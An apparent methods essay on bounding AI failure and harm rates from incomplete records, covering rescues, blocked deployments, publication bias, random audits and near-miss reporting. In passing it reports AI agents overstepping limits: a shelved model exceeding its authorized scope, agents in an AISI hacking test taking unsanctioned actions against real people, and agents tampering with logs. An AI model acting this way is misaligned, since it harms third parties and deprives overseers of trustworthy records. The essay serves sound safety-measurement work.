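Blocked deployments are harder to find, partly because companies have little reason to announce them. Reuters described an exception in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. The tests are evidence that the model misbehaved under those conditions, but they don't show how many users it would have harmed or whether OpenAI would have fixed the problem soon after release.

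Agencies that issue permits also leave some records of the deployments they block. According to the California State Assembly, California's DMV had taken action against only two makers of self-driving cars by June 2026. The DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. Federal investigators traced the crash to small rounding errors that made the driving system shut down, and found that the company had corrected the code immediately. The revocation therefore prevented later crashes only if the cars had other faults. To estimate what a block prevented, we have to compare it with what the company would have done without the block, which may include repairing the system.

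The other company, Cruise, agreed to halve its fleet in August 2023, after its cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine. On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV later revoked the company's permit.

A partial block like this can be informative, because the systems still in use show what the withdrawn ones might have done. If Cruise had chosen the withdrawn cars at random, the harm per car in the remaining half would be a fair estimate of what the others would have caused. But a single severe crash is far too little data to estimate that rate.

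### The outcome that nobody sees

When someone stops a failure, nobody learns whether it would have caused harm. This is a case of the *selective labels problem*, in which people's decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data. In a standard example, a judge who releases a defendant without bail learns whether that person returns for trial, but a judge who requires bail never learns whether the defendant would have returned without it.

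The released defendants may be a poor guide to the detained ones, because judges choose whom to release. If judges release the people who seem most reliable, the detained defendants would probably have missed court more often. The same problem applies to AI failures, because a supervisor who stops an agent may have noticed something especially dangerous.

Better reporting alone won't show which accidents human rescues and blocked deployments prevented. Those accidents never happened, so a company can't investigate them as it could, in principle, investigate an unrecorded accident.

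### How much harm rescues prevented

Suppose a company logs all 100 failures of an AI agent in a year. Staff catch 60 before any harm occurs, and 10 of the 40 they miss cause harm. With staff watching, 10% of failures cause harm.

Without any rescues, the 10 harmful failures would still have occurred, and anywhere from none to all of the 60 caught failures could also have caused harm. Between 10% and 70% of the failures would therefore have been harmful. This is the same worst-case method we used for missing records, applied to caught failures.

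| Assumption about the failures people caught | Share harmful without rescue | Harmful outcomes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% to 70% | 0 to 60 |
| At least as dangerous as those they missed | 25% to 70% | 15 to 60 |
| No more dangerous than those they missed | 10% to 25% | 0 to 15 |

The assumption in the middle row raises the lower limit because 25% of the missed failures (10 out of 40) caused harm. If the caught failures were at least that dangerous, at least 15 of the 60 would have caused harm. In general, if people catch a share *c* of failures and a share *h* of all failures causes harm anyway, then:

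*h* ≤ harmful share without rescue ≤ *h* + *c*

If the caught failures are at least as dangerous as the missed ones, the lower limit becomes *h*/(1 − *c*), which here is 0.10/0.40, or 25%.

Whether people catch the more dangerous failures depends on how they supervise. In the survey of developers, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. If people concentrate on such changes, the assumption is reasonable. But they may instead catch mainly obvious mistakes. A nurse will probably notice a dose that is ten times too high, but may miss a smaller error that is dangerous for a patient with kidney disease. If obvious mistakes tend to be less harmful, the bottom row is closer to the truth.

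The difference affects how much supervision is worth paying for. If each harmful outcome costs $10,000, rescues saved between $150,000 and $600,000 under the middle row's assumption, but at most $150,000 under the bottom row's.

### How much harm blocked deployments prevented

The same calculation works for reviews before release. Suppose a government department reviews 200 AI systems in a year and blocks 40, and 16 of the 160 it deploys cause serious harm. If it had deployed all 200, between 16 and 56 of them (8% to 28%) would have caused serious harm. If the blocked systems were at least as risky as the approved ones, at least 10% of them, or 4 systems, would have caused serious harm, which raises the lower limit to 20 systems, or 10% of the 200.

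Without an assumption about the reviewers, the share of needless blocks could be anything from 0% to 100% on these figures. If we assume the reviewers blocked the riskier systems, at least four of the 40 blocked systems would have caused harm, which lowers the maximum only to 90%.

That uncertainty matters because blocking a useful system forfeits its benefits. Suppose each system would bring $1 million in benefits, while a harmful one would also do $5 million in damage. Blocking then pays off on average if more than 20% of the blocked systems would have caused harm. The true share could be anywhere from 10% to 100%, so we can't tell whether the reviewers were too strict or not strict enough.

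Differences between reviewers can narrow the range. Suppose the department instead assigns the 200 proposals at random to two teams, with these results:

| | Strict team | Lenient team |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 100 | 100 |
| Blocked | 30 | 10 |
| Deployed and harmful | 5 | 13 |
| Range if the department had deployed everything | 5% to 35% | 13% to 23% |

Because the department assigned proposals at random, both teams should have received a similar mix, apart from chance variation. The lenient team's results therefore suggest that 13 to 23 of the strict team's 100 proposals would have caused harm. Five did, so the strict team's 30 blocks prevented harm in 8 to 18 cases. The other 12 to 22 blocks were needless. The range is still wide, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about whether reviewers recognise the riskier systems.

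### Why harm given failure needs near-miss logs

The number of harmful events depends on how often a system fails and how often a failure causes harm. If an agent causes harm in 10 out of a million runs, it might have failed only 10 times, with every failure causing harm, or 1,000 times, with people or safeguards preventing harm in 990 cases. A list of the 10 harmful events looks the same either way, but the company running the agent would need better supervision in the first case, while in the second it would probably gain more from making the agent fail less often.

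To separate the two, Srivastava and Sah call for pre-deployment tests with known error rates, or logs of failures caught before they took effect. The logs must include these near misses because the probability that a failure causes harm is the number of harmful failures divided by the number of all failures. If a company logs only the harmful ones, that probability will always appear to be 100%.

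However, near-miss logs don't show what would have happened if no one had intervened. In the example with 100 failures, a complete log gives a 10% probability of harm with staff watching, but the probability without staff could still be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

Srivastava and Sah avoid this uncertainty by assuming that a failure always causes harm if the faulty output takes effect. In our example, 40 failures took effect and 10 caused harm, so their assumption would overstate the harm fourfold. It would also imply that every failure would have caused harm without supervision, although at least 30% would not have.

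In an invented credit-scoring example, a lender handles 1,000 applications a month, 3% of which involve a failure, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. Human reviewers cost $100,000 a month and catch 85% of the 30 failures, or 25.5 on average. Without any assumption about how many of those would have caused harm, the reviewers could save the lender anywhere from zero to $1.275 million a month. But they pay for themselves by preventing two harmful failures, or about 8% of those they catch. The lender might well be confident that the true share is higher than that without knowing exactly what it is.

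### How correct warnings can narrow the bounds

Many companies use another AI system to warn people about possible failures, and they update it often. A randomized trial could measure how much the warnings help, but repeating the trial for every update is usually impractical. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses data from before a new model was introduced to calculate the range of effects it could have.

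Their main assumption is *counterfactual correctness*, which means that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Under this assumption, if the new model would have been right in an old case where the earlier prediction was wrong, the outcome would have been at least as good. They also treat one prediction, such as "no warning", as neutral, so people behave as they would without the model.

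Suppose staff supervised 100 agent actions without a warning system, and 74 ended without damage. The company runs a new monitor on the old logs, and experts then check whether each action was dangerous.

| What the monitor would have done | Actions | Ended well without the monitor | Could have ended well with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 70 | 56 | 56 |
| Correct warning | 24 | 12 | 12 to 24 |
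| False alarm | 6 | 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 68 to 86 |

If correct warnings never make an outcome worse, at least 12 of those 24 actions still end well. A false alarm can't improve an outcome but can worsen it, for example if someone interrupts a safe update halfway through and corrupts a database. The monitor might therefore prevent damage in up to 12 cases or cause it in up to six. Without the assumption about correct warnings, the lower limit would be 56 instead of 68.

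The method can also use data on earlier models. It assumes that people trust a more accurate model more, so its correct warnings help at least as much as a less accurate model's, and its mistakes do at least as much damage.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on data from a real experiment with judges and bail. They scored outcomes from 0 to 1, rewarding appearances in court and subtracting a small penalty when judges required bail. One test used only data from before judges had any warnings. The method gave a range of 0.62 to 0.76 for the new model, and the true value was about 0.70. An earlier method gave a range twice as wide. When the model issued warnings about many more defendants, the new method's range widened to 0.35 to 0.80, because the old data contained no outcomes after a warning.

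The method is hard to apply to rescues mainly because it requires knowing which predictions were correct. In the bail example, this means knowing whether each defendant would have missed court if released without bail. To test the method without some of this information, Zhang and colleagues hid it for everyone who hadn't been released without bail. The range widened to 0.59–0.79. It still contained the true value, but hiding the data this way violated the method's assumptions, so one successful simulation doesn't show that the bounds would hold elsewhere.

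The method is better suited to failures that experts can judge afterwards. They can often tell from a log that a command would have deleted a database, even if somebody stopped it. They would find it much harder to tell whether a chatbot's bad advice would have led users to hurt themselves.

Companies can test some of the assumptions with data from a trial of two models. For example, they can compare outcomes in cases where the models disagreed. If outcomes were better on average when people saw the wrong prediction, the assumption of counterfactual correctness is false. Passing this test doesn't prove the assumption, especially for a model that wasn't in the trial.

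It is also a strong assumption that the monitor has no effect on the outcomes of actions it doesn't flag. Staff who rely on it may pay less attention when it issues no warning, so some of the 56 unflagged actions that ended well without the monitor might end badly with it.

### Can simulations supply the missing outcomes?

We could use narrower bounds if a simulation could show what would have happened without a rescue. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues tried this for Waymo's self-driving cars in the Phoenix area (*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, 2020). In 2019 the cars drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators who could take control.

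For each takeover, Waymo's engineers started a simulation with the car's position, speed and sensor data, then let the same version of the driving software continue. They checked whether the simulated car's path overlapped with the recorded path of another vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. If it did, they modelled how the other person would have braked or swerved in response. If the simulation still ended in contact, they estimated how severe it would have been.

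More than 99.9% of takeovers wouldn't have led to any contact, according to the simulations. The table compares the predicted contacts with those that happened, one of which occurred during 65,000 miles driven without an operator in 2019 and 2020.

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag deployment | 3 | 5 |
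| Total | 18 | 29 |

In two of the 29 simulated cases, the car still made contact with another vehicle or object after the operator took over, but less severely than in the simulation. The operators therefore prevented 27 contacts. Without them, there would have been 46 contacts over the 6.1 million miles instead of 19, so the operators prevented about 59%.

Injuries were possible in 45% of the simulated contacts and 22% of the actual ones. This suggests that operators tended to prevent the more dangerous contacts, although the counts are small. It doesn't mean that a typical takeover prevented something dangerous, since there would almost never have been a contact without one.

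The estimate of 59% is sensitive to small errors. If simulated contacts made up less than 0.1% of takeovers, there must have been at least 27,000 takeovers. If one in 1,000 of the takeovers that showed no contact in simulation would really have led to contact, the number of prevented contacts would roughly double. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that there could be errors in either direction. In one simulation, the Waymo car stopped in front of a vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road, and the engineers assumed that the other driver wouldn't react. If that driver had swerved in time, there would have been no collision.

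Driving without an operator directly tests the simulations, because nobody in the car can take over. At the estimated rate of 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles, we would expect about 0.5 contacts in 65,000 driverless miles, and there was one. That is consistent with the simulations, but also with a rate several times higher or lower.

The results also depend on who was supervising. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them and monitored them for drowsiness. A distracted owner in the driver's seat would probably prevent fewer collisions.

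Software agents may be easier to simulate than cars. A company could restore a copy of the files and databases from just before someone interrupted the agent, then let the agent continue in an isolated environment. Repeating this several times would show how often the same situation led to damage.

Suppose the company does this for the 60 caught failures in our earlier example, and the simulations predict harm in 20 of them. Adding the 10 missed failures that did cause harm gives an estimate that 30% of all 100 failures would have caused harm without rescue. If the simulations could be wrong about up to 10 of the 60, the range is 20% to 40%, much narrower than the 10% to 70% range without simulations. The company could check the simulations' accuracy by also running them on the 40 missed failures, since it already knows that 10 of those caused harm. But accuracy on the missed failures wouldn't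 guarantee accuracy on the caught ones, which may have been of a different kind.

Simulations of blocked deployments are less convincing. After a takeover, Waymo had to predict only a few seconds of driving from a known starting point. To find out what a shelved model would have done, OpenAI would have to predict months of use by millions of people, including some who would try to misuse it. Pre-release tests can show that a model exceeds its authority in certain situations, but the harm also depends on how often users create those situations and whether anyone notices in time.

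Real-world tests have limits too. California's new rules require at least 50,000 test miles with a driver before an ordinary car can get a driverless permit. At the contact rate Waymo estimated for 2019, a car would have about a 69% chance of covering that distance without any contact, even if the driver never intervened. Schwall and colleagues say that even 6.1 million miles are too few to draw meaningful conclusions about how often the most severe crashes happen. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), neither simulation nor actual driving is enough by itself to decide whether a car is ready.

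## Allow for studies that found nothing and went unpublished

Simulations and trials can supply evidence that failure records lack, but some of these studies are never published. A team that gets past a chatbot's safeguards has a paper to publish, while a team that tries for a month and fails may start another project without publishing anything. According to *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference*, publication bias exists if a study's chance of reaching the literature depends on its results.

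Suppose 50 teams each try a different attack on the same model, and five of the attacks work. If all five successful teams publish but only one of the other 45 does, a reader will find six papers and conclude that 83% of attacks work, when the true figure is 10%. The selection ratio, which we used earlier for events, is 45 here.

Companies that test their own safeguards may have the opposite bias. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that developers' reports may emphasise the defences they evaluated and leave out attacks that nobody ran or results that are hard to disclose. Attack papers could therefore make a model look too weak while its developer's report makes it look too strong. Outsiders can also run more kinds of attack on a model whose weights are public, so more published failures may only mean the model is easier to test.

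Teams can also publish selectively from their own work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of researchers who run three trials and publish only the one with a positive result. A team can also score a single set of test runs in several ways and report only the positive result. If an AI system's safety hasn't changed, a team that tries 20 independent analyses has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one "significant" result at the 5% level.

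### What researchers have measured

The most direct way to measure unpublished research is to take a register of planned studies and check which ones report results. In *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025) did this for studies on ClinicalTrials.gov that mentioned AI or machine learning, looking for results both on the register and in journals.

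| Studies completed before 2021 | Number | Disclosed results within three years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 316 | 20.6% |
| Trials | 136 | 30.1% |
| Randomized trials | 74 | 36.5% |

The researchers found matching preprints for only eight of all 693 completed studies without disclosed results, including more recent ones. They may have missed some papers that didn't give the study's registration number in the expected place.

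These rates look low even for medicine. Vorland, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Publication of Results of Registered Trials With Published Study Protocols, 2011-2022*, estimated that about 36% of trials with a published protocol never published their main results. But researchers who publish a protocol are probably more likely than most to publish their results too.

Maru and colleagues measured nondisclosure, which doesn't show a bias against negative results. They don't know whether the undisclosed results were negative, and some teams may have run out of time or money.

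No comparable measurement seems to exist for research on AI failures and misuse. One obstacle is that there is no register to start from. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes pre-registration, the practice of publicly recording a study's plan before running it, as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), one of ten alignment papers met the standard for complete reporting. The 95% sampling interval for that share is 2% to 40%, and we can't estimate how many studies went unpublished from a sample of published papers.

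Evidence from nearby fields suggests the problem could be large. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sampled papers that use machine learning to solve equations from physics. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones.

Some psychology journals accept a study for publication before anyone knows its results, a format called a Registered Report. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of standard papers had positive results but only 44% of Registered Reports did. If 44% of all psychology studies had positive results, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely as a negative one to appear in a standard paper. That figure probably overstates the effect of publication alone, because researchers may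 choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas and may present negative results as positive in standard papers.

### A biology trial with no significant difference

Some researchers do publish results like these. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading mid-2025 models, and they worked for eight weeks without human guidance.

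The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% sampling interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

This result doesn't show that the models had no effect, because the interval includes both a large reduction in success and a more than twofold increase. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial didn't rule out even the effect they had planned for.

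The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect because so few people succeeded in either group. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference.

The researchers combined data from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI help also tended to get further through the steps of each task. This is some evidence of a modest benefit, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing the results.

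Leaving out trials like this would bias a summary upwards. With five successes in the internet group, the result would have been significant on the trial's one-sided test only if at least 13 people in the model group had succeeded, a ratio of about 2.6. If the model doubled the odds of success from a 6.6% baseline, the true ratio would be only about 1.9, so if only significant trials were published, their results would exaggerate the benefit.

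Selective reporting within the trial could have misled readers too. Among people who attended nearly all sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. A paper about that task alone would have suggested a clear benefit. Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome in advance, so readers could have noticed if it was missing.

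### How far unpublished studies could move an average

Suppose six published trials measure how much a model changes beginners' success rate at the same laboratory task. In this invented example, the changes are 24, 22, 20, 6, −2 and −10 percentage points, each with a standard error of 10 points. The average is 10 points, with a 95% sampling interval of 2 to 18. We want to know how wrong this average could be if other trials went unpublished.

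Copas and Jackson (2004), in *A Bound for Publication Bias Based on the Fraction of Unpublished Studies*, derived a limit that doesn't require us to know exactly how results affect publication. If there are *n* published and *m* unpublished studies, the published share is *p* = *n*/(*n* + *m*). The limit, as Henmi, Copas and Eguchi (2006), in *Confidence Intervals and P-values for Meta Analysis with Publication Bias*, restate it, is:

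largest bias = *s* × *φ*(*z*) / *p*

Here *z* is the value with a share *p* of the area under the standard normal curve to its left, and *φ*(*z*) is the height of the curve at *z*. If all the studies have the same standard error, *s* is that error. Otherwise, *s* is the sum of 1/*σ* divided by the sum of 1/*σ*², where *σ* is each published study's standard error.

If all studies have the same standard error, the bias is largest when only the highest results are published. The top half of a normal distribution averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so if half of all studies are unpublished, the bias can be up to about 0.8 of one study's standard error.

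| Share of studies unpublished | Largest bias, in standard errors of one study |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.8 |
| 63.5% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.8 |

The 63.5% row matches the share of randomized trials in Maru and colleagues' sample with no disclosed results after three years.

In our example, six unpublished trials could have inflated the average by up to 8 points, so the true effect might be as low as 2 points, even before allowing for chance. Ten unpublished trials could account for the whole 10 points.

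As with the bounds on a share, more published trials wouldn't lower this limit if the fraction of trials published stayed the same. Henmi and colleagues extend the method to give wider intervals that allow for both chance and unpublished studies.

The limit assumes that larger studies are, on average, at least as likely to be published as smaller ones. Maru and colleagues' data support this for trials, since 30.8% of those with more than 1,000 participants were published in a journal within three years, compared with 17.4% of smaller ones. But among observational studies, the smaller ones were slightly more likely to be published. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* that the assumption can also fail when publication depends on statistical significance, and they propose a method that covers more of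 these cases.

### How strong publication bias would have to be

In *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses*, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020) call a result "affirmative" if it is statistically significant and in the direction that researchers or journals prefer. They ask how many times more likely publication would have to be for affirmative results than for other results before a conclusion no longer held.

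If journals prefer evidence that models help, the results of 24, 22 and 20 points are affirmative, because each is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. The other three are not. Suppose an affirmative result is *η* times as likely to appear as any other result. To correct for this, we count each non-affirmative study *η* times. The affirmative results add up to 66 and the others to −6, so:

corrected average = (66 − 6*η*) / (3 + 3*η*)

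| How many times likelier affirmative results are to appear | Corrected average, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 11 | 0 |
| Almost infinitely | −2 |

The publication-bias ratio would have to be 11 to reduce the average to zero. But a ratio of about 2.4 would be enough to change a decision that depends on models adding at least 5 points, and the sampling interval would include zero at an even lower ratio, about 1.4.

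If the studies had different standard errors, we would multiply each result by 1/*σ*² before adding. If the non-affirmative total is then negative, the ratio that reduces the average to zero is the affirmative total divided by the absolute value of the non-affirmative total. If the non-affirmative total is positive, no amount of this kind of bias can reduce the average to zero.

Across 58 meta-analyses, mostly from medicine and psychology, Mathur and VanderWeele estimated that the average ratio was 1.17 and that 95% of the true ratios were below about 3.5. An elevenfold ratio would be extreme by that standard, but 2.4 would not.

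The ratio could easily be higher in AI safety research. Mathur and VanderWeele suspect that their estimates were low partly because the meta-analyses included results that papers reported but didn't emphasise. A reader who collects only headline findings about AI attacks would leave such results out.

The last row of the table is the worst case under this method, which is the average of the non-affirmative studies alone. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) applied this test to published medical research. In 99 trials, less damaging needles for spinal taps halved the risk of headache. The 68 non-affirmative trials alone still showed a 29% reduction, so publication bias of this kind couldn't explain the benefit. The apparent benefit of a group of cancer drugs disappeared in the worst case, which leaves open whether milder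 bias would also remove it.

The method assumes that, among non-affirmative studies, those with larger effects are no more likely to be published than those with smaller ones. It also needs at least one non-affirmative study, so it can't correct a literature made up entirely of successful attacks. Because attack researchers and developers may prefer opposite results, their studies need separate analyses.

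### Why fail-safe N is weaker

An older measure, *fail-safe N*, is the number of unpublished studies with an average effect of zero that would make a significant result non-significant. In our example, four such trials would be enough if they had the same standard error as the published ones.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the missing results average zero. If they averaged −10 points, a single trial would be enough. This is a serious problem because publication bias tends to hide unfavourable results. If the true effect were zero and the favourable results were published, the missing ones would average less than zero.

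Mathur and VanderWeele add that fail-safe N usually assumes the same true effect in every study. It also focuses on statistical significance, but a decision may depend on whether the effect is at least 5 points.

### When an average has no useful meaning

These corrections make sense only if the average answers a question somebody has. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those novices did their tasks on a computer, whereas Hong and colleagues' participants had to handle real cells and DNA.

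Without the laboratory trial, a reader might assume that the fourfold improvement carries over to physical work. Averaging the two studies would also be a mistake, because the precision-weighted ratio of about 3.3 describes neither accuracy on a computer nor success in a laboratory. Both results can be right, since someone may get a good explanation of a procedure from a model and still be unable to carry it out.

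Differences between models cause the same problem. An average over systems from 2023 and 2026 may not describe any system that people now use, and a safeguard that failed in March may hold after an update in April. Even for one model, *Safety Under Scaffolding* found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse the surrounding software's apparent effect on safety. Studies that differ in these ways are better reported separately, even if each one is too small to settle the question.

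## Report the result and collect records that would narrow the bounds

Mengesha and colleagues point out that there is no agreed way to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time. Two people can start from the same record, make different assumptions about the missing cases and publish very different percentages. A short standard reporting form would let readers see where the two disagree.

### A form for reporting a conclusion

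The table shows such a form, filled in for the claim that most AI failures cause harm. The data are the failures in the Agent Incident Registry (AIR) that did not involve an attacker.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of all AI failures without an attacker, from 2022 to early September 2026, that harmed a real party |
| Recorded value | 87 of 92, or 95% (sampling interval 88% to 98%) |
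| Missing fraction and its source | Unknown, with no published estimate; 50% and 90% are illustrations |
| Bounds without assumptions about the missing cases | 47% to 97% if half are missing; 9% to 99% if 90% are missing |
| Bounds if harmful failures are at least as likely to enter the record | 47% to 95% if half are missing; 9% to 95% if 90% are missing |
| Bounds if the selection ratio is 1 to 10 | 64% to 95% |
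| Bounds if the selection ratio is 1 to 100 | 15% to 95% |
| Tipping point | A selection ratio of 17.4, or 82 more missing near misses than missing harmful failures |
| Verdict | Not established, and probably false |

The verdict should hold under every assumption the writer considers defensible. Here "not established" reflects the lack of data to justify capping the selection ratio at 10, and "probably false" reflects a judgement that the tipping point has been passed.

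The most common error is to read the sampling interval, here 88% to 98%, as a bound on the true share.

Writers can also easily choose an assumption after seeing how it changes the result. A writer who wants to say that most failures cause harm can cap the selection ratio at 10, while an opponent can set it at 100 and report that 15% do. Writing down the range and the reason for it before calculating anything makes this harder. Reporting the tipping point also helps, because readers can compare it with their own view of the selection ratio.

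Other errors are harder to spot. People sometimes quote the midpoint of the bounds as a best guess, though the calculation doesn't make 72% more likely than 50% or 90%. They may also apply a missing fraction estimated for accidents to near misses.

### Why a small random audit can beat a larger catalogue

Suppose a company has logs of 10,000 agent runs. Staff have confirmed 50 as failures, and nobody has examined the other 9,950. The failure rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if all the unexamined runs succeeded, to 100%, if they all failed.

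Now suppose reviewers pick 300 of the 9,950 unexamined runs at random and find no failures. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure share among those 9,950 runs is 3/300, or 1%, which is about 100 runs. Adding the 50 known failures gives 150, so the upper limit for all 10,000 runs falls from 100% to about 1.5%.

As with AIR, ten times as much of the same data would have left the range unchanged. Reviewing 300 runs chosen for convenience wouldn't have helped much either. If none of them had failed, the company could have ruled out failure only in those 300, and the upper limit would have been 97%.

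Unlike the other limits, the 1.5% depends partly on luck, because a random sample can happen to miss the failures.

An audit that does find failures is just as useful. If it found three in the 300 runs, the best estimate would be about 100 failures among the unexamined runs and 150 in all, with a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 3.4% for the share of all runs that failed.

### Two-phase sampling

Choosing which runs to check at random wastes effort when failures are rare. In *two-phase sampling*, researchers first collect easily obtained information about every case, then use it to group the cases and decide what proportion of each group to examine closely. The breast cancer study by Ge and colleagues used a simple version, combining hospitals' reports for all patients with a detailed check of 200 patients chosen at random.

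Suppose an automated monitor rates how suspicious each of the 10,000 runs looks. Reviewers check every run rated high, a fifth of those rated medium and a thirtieth of the rest.

| Monitor's rating | Runs | Reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Medium | 950 | 190 | 19 | 95 |
| Low | 9,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 540 | 59 | 135 |

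Each failure with a medium rating counts five times because reviewers checked one in five of those runs. The estimated failure share is therefore 135/10,000, or 1.35%. If reviewers had instead picked 540 of all 10,000 runs at random, they would have found only about seven failures, which is too few to learn much from.

The same audit can correct the estimated share of failures that cause harm. If 30 of the 40 failures with a high rating caused harm, a company that looked only at those would report 75%. If one of the 19 failures with a medium rating also caused harm, it represents five harmful failures, and the estimated share for all failures falls to 35/135, or 26%. This correction depends heavily on one case, so the company might want to review more runs with a medium rating. By the rule of three, the low-rated runs could also contain up to about 90 failures, so a careful write-up would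 give that limit next to the estimate of zero failures.

### What an audit needs

The logs must be complete and accurate. If the agents in the first example had also made 500 unlogged runs, all of those could have failed, and the upper limit would rise from 1.5% to about 6%. Accuracy isn't guaranteed when agents can tamper with the logs, as agents did in the Hugging Face breach.

A random number generator should choose the runs, and nobody should be able to swap an awkward one for another. Reviewers can use the monitor's ratings to decide how often to sample each group, but every run needs a known chance of selection above zero. If the company never checks runs with a low rating, the audit can't bound the number of failures among them.

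Reviewers may also miss failures in the runs they examine. If they notice only half of all failures, finding none in 300 runs limits the failure share among unexamined runs to 2% instead of 1%. A company can measure the share of failures that reviewers notice by secretly mixing known failures into the sample.

NASA had trouble with similar requirements when it surveyed pilots for the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service, a research project meant to produce statistically meaningful safety data. A National Academies committee found that some questions defined events vaguely, and others asked for information that pilots wouldn't have had without analysing the flight afterwards. The questionnaires also combined events from very different parts of the industry, and nobody could separate them afterwards. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called the project a successful proof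 of concept but thought the survey of airline pilots needed revision before being used again.

An AI audit could fail for the same reasons. The question "Did the agent delete a file that the user hadn't asked it to delete?" is specific enough that two reviewers could probably agree on the answer from a log, whereas "Did the agent behave unsafely?" is too vague. Where no logs exist, researchers could survey a random sample of users, much as crime researchers ask people about offences they never reported to the police.

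### A test record that includes the uneventful runs

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had targeted real people and organisations during one of its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. The report is useful for estimating a rate mainly because it also accounts for the other 112 runs.

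| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The rate depends on whether it counts actions or runs. Dividing the 19 out-of-bounds actions by 122 runs gives 16%, about twice the share of runs that had any such action, because some runs had several.

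These 112 runs count as negative results because AISI examined them. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving one system, which led staff to a run in which an agent had proposed malicious code to a public software project. Staff then reviewed the full set with automated scans and expert analysis and identified 10 runs. If they had stopped after the first, the share could have been anywhere from 0.8% to 100%.

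A list built from harmful outcomes might have omitted the whole episode. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and the most serious attempt failed because a project maintainer rejected the code. The episode is therefore a human rescue and, unlike most such cases, has a known denominator.

The 8% still applies only to this test, in which AISI allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, AISI also set the task up wrongly, so the agent believed there was no solution within the rules. The 95% sampling interval of about 4.5% to 14% is probably too narrow even for repeats of the same test, because some agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in a quarter of runs on average would have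 a 7.5% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine.

AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Until it finishes, those earlier tests should not count as negative results.

### How aviation collects near misses

Most failures happen outside a laboratory, where nobody reviews every run. The usual proposal is to ask people to report near misses through a system modeled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

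The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to run such a scheme itself. It promised to waive some penalties, but as *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains, people in aviation were wary of giving sensitive information to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, to take over.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees something unsafe can send NASA a report. The FAA says that reporting within ten days earns limited immunity from its penalties. An analyst removes anything that could identify the people involved. If the hazard looks serious, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. According to *CALLBACK*, the reporting system's newsletter, NASA receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts.

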